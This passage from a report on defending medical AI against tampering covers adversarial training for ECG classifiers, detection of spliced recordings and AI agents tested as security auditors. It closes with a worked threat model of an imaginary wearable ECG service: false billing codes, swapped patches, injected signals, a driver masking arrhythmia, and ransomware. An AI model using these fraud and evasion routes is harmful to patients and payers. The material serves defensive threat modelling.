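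They recommend a mixture of the two, which also resisted 90.2% of the forgeries but classified only 71.2% of unaltered recordings correctly. If the training forgeries raise the ST segment by about as much as a real heart attack does, a network that learns to label them healthy may also learn to miss real heart attacks, and the overall accuracy figure would not show it.

Researchers in other fields also report drawbacks to this kind of training. *FrameShield* (2025), on software that detects unusual events in video, describes the loss of ordinary accuracy as intrinsic to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a review of attacks on industrial sensor networks, reports that the gains vary with the model and the strength of the attack. For two simple kinds of model, retraining recovered only about 6% and 11% of performance.

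Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, found no such loss of performance. They trained a model to detect weak pumping of the heart from children's ECGs, using 124,265 recordings from a US children's hospital. For adversarial training, they altered only the 30% of recordings the model was least sure about, and used a second network to keep the changes realistic. With all the data, the model did as well as it had without adversarial training, or slightly better. With a tenth of the data, its score for ranking sick children above healthy ones fell from 0.94 to 0.88, and adversarial training brought it back to within 0.03 of the full-data result.

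Yang and colleagues wanted a model that small hospitals could train on few recordings, so they never tested it against an attacker. Their result shows that training on altered ECGs need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that the model would resist a determined attacker. The same caution applies to *TRACE* (2026), an ECG model that its developers tested with random noise, slow drift and missing leads. Without adversarial training, it did better on the noise and missing-lead tests than the other models they trained the same way. But an attacker's noise is calculated to fool the model, and according to the *Science* article, the probability of such noise occurring by chance is almost zero.

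Finlayson and colleagues call the loss of accuracy an ethical problem, because protecting against attacks may mean misdiagnosing honest patients. They recommend quantifying the trade-off. Suppose robust training adds one percentage point to the error rate on ordinary recordings and cuts the success rate of attacks by 80 points. If every error does equal harm, the training is worthwhile only when more than about 1.2% of recordings are under attack. For a service with 100,000 patients, that is over 1,200 attackers a year, all using perturbations. The documented cases give no evidence of that many, so robust training is hard to justify at present unless it does not reduce accuracy, as in Yang and colleagues' study.

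### Detecting tampering from the signal

Deshpande and colleagues tested whether software can detect a spliced ECG without a hash to compare it against. They recorded 54 people sitting, standing, bending, climbing stairs, jumping, walking and running, then cut the recordings into four-second windows. In half the windows, they replaced part of the signal with another person's, recorded during the same activity. They used six splicing patterns, ranging from replacing half the window in one block to inserting short fragments at random places, and smoothed each join.

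The best of the seven models averaged 99.45% accuracy. It combined a convolutional network, which picks up local shapes, with a transformer, which compares distant parts of the signal. It did slightly worse on single-block swaps, which contain fewer joins, scoring 98.46% when half the window came from someone else. A plain convolutional network may be a better choice for a small wearable device. It averaged 99.16% with about a fifteenth of the computation, though its results varied more between training runs.

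Even the best model would raise many false alarms. Judging by its published scores, it wrongly flagged about 0.5% of untouched windows. A two-week recording contains about 302,000 four-second windows, so an untouched recording would trigger about 1,500 false alarms. A service would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for clusters, which would help an attacker who makes only a few splices.

The participants were mostly healthy and young, with average ages between 22 and 30 in the four groups, and arrhythmias may look more like tampering than healthy heartbeats do. The windows also overlapped by 30%, and the study doesn't report splitting the training and test data by person. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from testing on people whose data was also used in training.

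All six patterns were splices of one person's ECG into another's. The splicing tests did not include an injected signal, a small calculated perturbation or a patch worn by a relative for the whole two weeks, which would leave no joins to detect. Deshpande and colleagues propose a separate identity check for recordings replaced in full. Their splice detector is useful against an attacker who can edit files, but a hash taken at capture would detect those edits more reliably.

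### AI agents as security testers

A team can't tell how its classifier responds to attacks without trying them, and most clinics have nobody who can do this. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) says that healthcare organisations deploy clinical models without formal adversarial testing, and examines whether AI agents could do the testing.

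Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions with outline code for four tests. They measured:

- how far small calculated changes reduced the model's performance
- whether an outsider could tell which patients were in the training data
- whether the model's stated probabilities matched real outcomes
- how many steps it took to push a patient's data across the line between two labels

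Each agent had to write working code, run the tests and combine the results into a score out of 100. Each agent audited six models, three times per model. Three of the models classified breast tumours and three predicted deaths in intensive care.

| Agent | Audits completed correctly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

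In five of its seven failures, GPT-4o ended the session before writing the report. In another, it combined correct results with the wrong arithmetic, and in the last it submitted an empty file. Someone relying on the agent would notice a missing report but might not notice a wrong total.

When an audit costs less than a dollar, cost is not a good reason to skip testing. But the agents followed instructions and did not look for weaknesses on their own, and success meant matching Eniolade's reference numbers. All six models were simple ones that work on tables of measurements. No agent tested an ECG or image classifier, and Eniolade says the task would need changes before it could test neural networks. The scoring scheme comes from an earlier preprint by Eniolade and has not had independent peer review.

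The combined score can also mislead. The weights are 35% for small changes, 25% for privacy and 20% for each of the other two. A model that failed completely under small changes but was perfect otherwise would score 65, just enough for the scheme's "conditional" verdict. A team that uses such an audit should read the four results separately and give most weight to those that match its ranked threats. It should also assume that an attacker can use the same agent, which makes the step "calculate the signal" in an attack tree easier.

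### Act now or wait

The *Science* article discusses when health systems should intervene, drawing on an idea from the early internet. The internet's designers often left problems for users to solve at the ends of the network instead of building solutions into it. Leaving a problem until it arises keeps a system simple and flexible. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor and co-author of the article, had earlier called this the procrastination principle.

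Acting early could give hospitals safer systems and procedures before anyone attacks them. Hospitals also replace software so slowly that a late defence may take years to install. But early rules could lock hospitals into inaccurate threat models and clumsy regulation, and leave them less able to respond to unforeseen threats. Finlayson and colleagues rejected the strictest option, banning vulnerable algorithms until they are robust, because it might do more harm than good to the patients those algorithms could help.

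Readers interpreted the article differently. Harvard Law School summarised it as a call to address the problem before it becomes prevalent, while BINUS's *Bracing Medical AI Systems for Attacks* described it as advice to wait but be ready to defend. Both readings are fair, because the article recommends modest steps such as hashing while leaving the larger question open. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where Zittrain works, stressed that technical solutions alone would not be enough. Slee complained at the time that researchers were fascinated by adversarial examples, publishing several papers a day about them, while the workarounds that doctors would probably need seemed boring.

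Seven years later, none of the fraud cases described earlier involves an adversarial example against a diagnostic classifier, which favours waiting. Changes in the threats also support the worry about lock-in. A rule written in 2019 around tiny pixel changes would have missed hidden instructions to language models, an attack that takes less skill. Regulators have since moved towards general duties, some still in draft or postponed, and have not required a particular defence.

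A team can retrain a classifier later, but it can't go back and hash last year's recordings at the time they were made. Waiting for evidence of attacks also makes sense only if someone would notice them, and without original recordings and logs an investigator may have nothing to compare. It is therefore better to start preserving evidence now and to change the model only when a team's own tests or cases call for it. Hashes, raw files and logs are cheap to keep, and they can be useful even if the team guesses the method of attack wrong.

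### When no special defence is justified

Many teams will find that nobody on their list gains enough from fooling the classifier to bother. This is likely where a payer relies on the billing code and never asks for a recording, where a physician reads every trace and treats the software's answer as a suggestion, or where there is a much easier way to cheat that a stronger classifier would not block. These teams should keep the logins, updates and backups that any medical computer system needs, and spend nothing extra on defending the classifier.

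If submitting a false billing code is easier than fooling the classifier, the defence budget belongs in claims auditing. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* uses software to group hospitals' records and flag outliers for auditors. It warns that software trained on known frauds may keep looking for old patterns. Searching for outliers reduces this problem but may miss a practice that most hospitals share.

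Sometimes the best response is to remove the reason for cheating, for example by letting doctors appeal the software's decisions, which would have helped the dermatologist with the wrongly classified mole. The *Science* article imagines a doctor whose patient desperately needs an opioid that an insurer's software will refuse, and who enters codes or phrases chosen to get it approved. Software that detected those phrases would leave the patient without the drug, while an appeal could get the drug approved and leave an honest record of the software's mistake.

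## A worked threat model for a wearable ECG service

This example service is imaginary, and every number about it is an assumption. A clinic fits a patch on a patient, who wears it at home for two weeks. The patch sends its recording through the patient's phone to a company's server, where a classifier looks for atrial fibrillation. The company sends a report to the clinic without anyone reading the trace. If the patient has atrial fibrillation, the clinic runs follow-up tests and an insurer (the payer) pays for them.

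MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) also uses an imaginary device, an ankle monitor that predicts strokes, so that readers don't get caught up in the merits of a real treatment. The wearer puts it on at night for one to three months, and an algorithm on a remote server analyses the readings. The monitor is similar enough to the ECG service that a few of its details are borrowed below.

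The service modeled here has no human reader, which makes signal injection as easy as possible. If injection still ranks low as a threat, it should rank even lower in a service where someone looks at the trace.

### Three ways for the clinic to cheat

Suppose the clinic can make $400 from each false claim for follow-up tests, and would lose $100,000 if the payer or the police found out. It could cheat in three ways:

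| Fraud | What the clinic does | Chance that the payer pays | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| False code | Bills for atrial fibrillation although the report shows none | 95% | $0 |
| Swapped patch | Fits the patch on someone who has atrial fibrillation, under the patient's name | 90% | $100 |
| Signal injection | Hides a circuit in the patch that adds a false signal | 42% | $50 |

The person wearing the patch gets the $100. The $50 is the $500 cost of injection from the earlier attack tree, spread over ten claims. The 42% comes from the 2026 signal-injection study, where the injected signal imitated a different arrhythmia, so it may overstate this attack's success rate.

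Rearranging the expected-gain formula shows that a fraud stops being profitable when the chance of getting caught reaches (*p* × *G* − *C*) ÷ *F*, the average profit before penalties divided by the penalty.

- False code: (0.95 × $400 − $0) ÷ $100,000 = 0.38%
- Swapped patch: (0.90 × $400 − $100) ÷ $100,000 = 0.26%
- Signal injection: (0.42 × $400 − $50) ÷ $100,000 = 0.12%

A clinic that estimates a 0.3% chance of getting caught per claim would therefore expect to profit from false codes and lose money on the other two frauds. If the chance is the same for all three, the fraud with the highest break-even figure is also the most profitable.

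These percentages are small because the penalty is 250 times the gain. The chance of being caught also grows with each false claim. A clinic that submitted 100 false claims a year, each with a 0.38% chance of discovery, would have about a 32% chance of being caught that year.

### Comparing the assumptions with real checks

Medicare initially refused 10% of claims for doctors' and outpatient services in 2024, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare. The assumed 95% chance of payment may therefore be slightly too high, though a false claim written to pass could do better than an honest one with a mistake in it. At 90%, the false code's break-even chance would be 0.36%.

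Medicare's contractors must pay a claim with no visible errors within 30 days. They screen claims against more than 4.5 million coding rules, one of which stops a clinic from billing for a heart rhythm strip alongside the 12-lead ECG that already includes it. These rules compare one code with another, so a false diagnosis that matches the billed tests would pass the screening.

Few claims are checked against medical records. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted about 1.4 million such reviews in 2012, against more than a billion claims, or at most 0.14%. If those reviews were the only risk, false codes would be profitable even if reviewers caught every one they checked. But reviewers choose many of their targets, and Medicare uses software to look for odd billing patterns, so a clinic that cheats often should expect more scrutiny than average.

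A fraudster may be in more danger from colleagues than from auditors. According to JD Supra, whistleblowers' lawsuits produced more than 77% of the money from False Claims Act judgments and settlements in fiscal 2025, across all industries. In the LifeWatch heart-monitoring case, the Department of Justice said that a whistleblower who worked for one of the company's customers would receive about $2.3 million. A nurse or paid wearer who knows about a swapped patch could also hope for a share. Entering a false billing code carries less of this risk because a clerk can do it alone.

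The $100,000 penalty is harder to judge. Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) gives a range of $14,308 to $28,619 per false claim. ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026), on customs fraud under the same law, gives the same range and adds at least three times the government's loss. With three times the loss added, one $400 claim would cost between $15,508 and $29,819, so $100,000 is about the cost of three to six such claims.

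A clinic can also lose the right to bill Medicare. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports in *Crushing Fraud* that it took this right from 5,586 providers and suppliers in 2025. Losing it could cost a clinic with mostly older patients far more than $100,000. Changing the penalty scales all three break-even figures by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

### What happens when the payer adds checks

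Suppose the payer now requires the classifier's confirmation with each claim. A false code then succeeds only 5% of the time, when the payer overlooks a missing report, and its break-even chance falls to 0.02%. The swapped patch and the injected signal are unaffected because both produce a report that confirms the diagnosis.

The payer then adds an identity check that compares the heartbeat with an earlier recording of the same patient. The swapped patch now succeeds 10% of the time and brings in $40 on average, but paying the wearer still costs $100. The clinic therefore loses an average of $60 per attempt, even if nobody catches it.

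This table gives the break-even chance of getting caught under each combination of checks.

| Fraud | No checks | Confirmation only | Identity check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False code | 0.38% | 0.02% | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| Swapped patch | 0.26% | 0.26% | Loses money | Loses money |
| Signal injection | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Injection is the clinic's best fraud only when the payer uses both checks. If the payer used only confirmation, the clinic would swap patches, and if the payer used only an identity check, the clinic would keep entering false codes.

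The two checks are still worth having, even though they make injection the clinic's best remaining option, because they cut the most the clinic can expect to gain from one attempt, before any penalty, from $380 to $118.

The assumed 10% is close to the 7.62% of impostors accepted by one of the heartbeat-recognition systems described earlier. The 7.62% figure holds only if the reference recording is genuine, and a dishonest clinic that fits the patch could use the impostor for both the reference and the later recording. The payer therefore needs a reference from another provider, or a supervised second recording of a few patients chosen at random.

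The confirmation rule could be simpler, because the payer can tell without reading any traces when a clinic has billed for more cases of atrial fibrillation than the service has reported. MedPAC describes an Alaska rheumatologist who bought 369 units of medication and billed for 4,829. With a monthly count of positive reports for each clinic, the payer could spot the same kind of gap.

Medicare already requires approval in advance for some services. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) reports 423,830 requests for this approval for hospital outpatient services, and reviewers refused 20.8% of them. Those refusals don't measure fraud, because they include honest requests that didn't meet the rules, but they do show how much more a payer sees when it checks every request than when it reviews a small fraction of claims afterwards.

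In 2026 Medicare also began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in parts of six states. MedPAC's examples of services in the test, such as nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, don't include heart monitoring. The companies that review the requests earn a percentage of the spending they prevent. If the imaginary payer copied this arrangement, the team would have to add the reviewing company to its list of actors, because that company would gain when the classifier missed an illness.

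### Changing one assumption

The 42% success rate is the least certain number in the example, so it is the first to vary. With both checks in place, a false code earns an average of $20 per attempt before penalties. Injection earns more only if it works more than 17.5% of the time (0.175 × $400 − $50 = $20), and below 12.5% it loses money even with no risk of discovery. If the true rate were 10%, the clinic's best remaining fraud would be a false code that hardly ever works, and the two checks would nearly have solved the problem.

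A human reader could have the same effect. If a technician rejected just over 70% of the injected traces that fooled the classifier, the success rate would fall from 42% to below 12.5%. This assumes the technician is competent. MedPAC describes a Maryland supplier of portable X-rays that used an unlicensed reviewer and billed under the names of physicians who had not seen the images. Two patients died after missed diagnoses.

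Even a fairly poor identity check can move injection ahead of the swapped patch in the ranking. This happens once swaps succeed less than 54.5% of the time, so the check only has to stop about four in ten of the swaps that would otherwise succeed.

One weakness of the example is that it gives every fraud the same risk of discovery, even though the recording contradicts a false code but supports the claim after a patch swap. With no checks in place, the swap becomes the clinic's better choice if its risk of discovery is more than 0.12 percentage points lower than the false code's. Injection is the best choice only if its risk is more than 0.26 points lower than the false code's and more than 0.14 points lower than the swap's.

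Reviews at the 2012 rate, which covered at most 0.14% of claims, could barely account for the 0.12-point gap if they exposed every false code and no swapped patches, and they could not account for the 0.26-point gap. The finding that injection ranks last without the two checks therefore probably holds for a clinic with an average risk of review. It is less certain for a clinic that auditors already suspect, because that clinic might pay more for a forgery that would survive an audit.

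### A driver who hides atrial fibrillation

Suppose a bus driver has intermittent atrial fibrillation, and an employer asks for a clean two-week report. The driver wants the classifier to miss the arrhythmia, the opposite of the error the clinic wants. The driver also has a different reason to take the risk, because the driver might lose the job either by submitting an honest report or by getting caught cheating. The penalty for cheating therefore adds little to what the driver already stands to lose.

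The driver's simplest option is to have a healthy relative wear the patch. Taking the patch off during an episode is harder, because many people don't feel every episode. Injecting a signal is harder than either, and the driver would have no reason to try it unless the service had blocked the other two methods.

The design of the phone app affects how easily a wearer can leave the patch off. With MITRE and MDIC's ankle monitor, the wearer gets a notice in the app after 24 hours without an upload and an email after 72. A wearer who leaves the patch off on purpose already knows why there is a gap, so the imaginary service should notify the clinic instead. It should also withhold a clean report if the patch recorded for less than, say, 12 of the 14 days.

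To detect a swap, the service can compare later recordings with the first minutes after fitting, because this clinic has no reason to help the driver cheat. But the P wave disappears during atrial fibrillation, so the software might classify a real episode as someone else's heartbeat. A person should read the stretches that don't match, since discarding them could remove the evidence the service is looking for.

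The driver's attack ranks above the clinic's frauds because it takes no skill and could lead to a stroke at the wheel. Ono and colleagues note that patients who mask an arrhythmia may harm others as well as themselves, and a driver could harm passengers. The employer could weaken the motive by letting drivers return to work once treatment has controlled the condition.

### An extortionist on the network

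The extortionist could lock the server, copy the recordings or alter a few of them, and then demand a ransom. Retraining the classifier would not prevent any of these attacks.

The break-even calculation is of little use here, because the attacker gains whatever the company will pay and the police may never reach them. The team can instead ask how long the service could run without its server. This threat ranks first because wearers whose reports arrive late may go without anticoagulants during the delay, and all of them are affected at once.

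The patches are a useful backup. MITRE and MDIC's ankle monitor can store up to two weeks of readings. If the imaginary patch does the same and keeps its data until the clinic has filed the report, locking the server would delay the company's work but destroy few recordings. But the ankle monitor's app can also erase the device's data and install new software on it. If the patch had those functions, an intruder who controlled the server behind the app might be able to tamper with the patches too. The patch should therefore accept only software signed by the manufacturer and should not erase anything on a remote command.

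Hashing each recording at capture helps against an attacker who threatens to alter recordings. If the hashes are stored elsewhere, the company could find the changed files in an afternoon instead of asking thousands of patients to repeat the test. Hashes don't stop an attacker from publishing recordings, which only encryption and tighter access can prevent.

### The finished document

According to MITRE and MDIC, a well-developed threat model records how the system should work, the trade-offs in its design, the threats that remain and the measures against them. Their playbook gives four ways to respond to a threat: eliminate it, mitigate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The table below is the core of the threat model for the imaginary service. It ranks threats by severity and ease, then by expected gain, assuming that the payer pays on the code alone.

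| Rank | Actor | Goal | Route | Constraint | Defence | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extortionist | A ransom | Lock the server, or copy or alter recordings | Needs a way into the network | Offline backups, data kept on the patch, hashes, signed updates | A new supplier or remote connection; a backup that fails a test |
| 2 | Driver | A report without atrial fibrillation | A healthy relative wears the patch, or the driver takes it off | The clinic fits the patch; gaps show in the recording | Comparison with the first minutes after fitting; minimum wearing time | Another employer or a licensing office starts to ask for reports; the service starts to mail patches |
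| 3 | Clinic | Payment for needless tests | False code | The report contradicts the claim | Payer compares claims with positive reports | The payer changes the evidence it asks for |
| 4 | Clinic | Payment for needless tests | Swapped patch | Needs a willing wearer and silent staff | Reference recording from another provider; supervised repeats | The payer starts to require confirmation |
| 5 | Clinic | Payment for needless tests | Signal injection | Needs equipment, skill and knowledge of the classifier | Accept for now; keep raw recordings; test the classifier yearly | The payer uses both checks; a test shows success above 17.5% |

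The document should also list every assumption with its source, its date and the name of someone who will keep it up to date.

A reviewer who did not help write the document should ask:

- Which numbers did the team measure, and which did it make up? In this example it made up nearly all of them, so the order of the threats deserves more trust than the percentages.
- How far would each number have to move to change the ranking? If the answer is "slightly", the team should measure that number before it spends money on a defence.
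- Does any defence depend on the person it is meant to stop? An identity check that relies on a dishonest clinic's own reference recording does.
- Would each attack still work if the classifier never made a mistake? In the table, only injection would fail.
- Who agreed to accept the threats that have no defence yet, and does that person have the authority to do so?
- How would the team find out that a trigger had occurred? An employer that starts asking drivers for reports, for example, may never tell the service.
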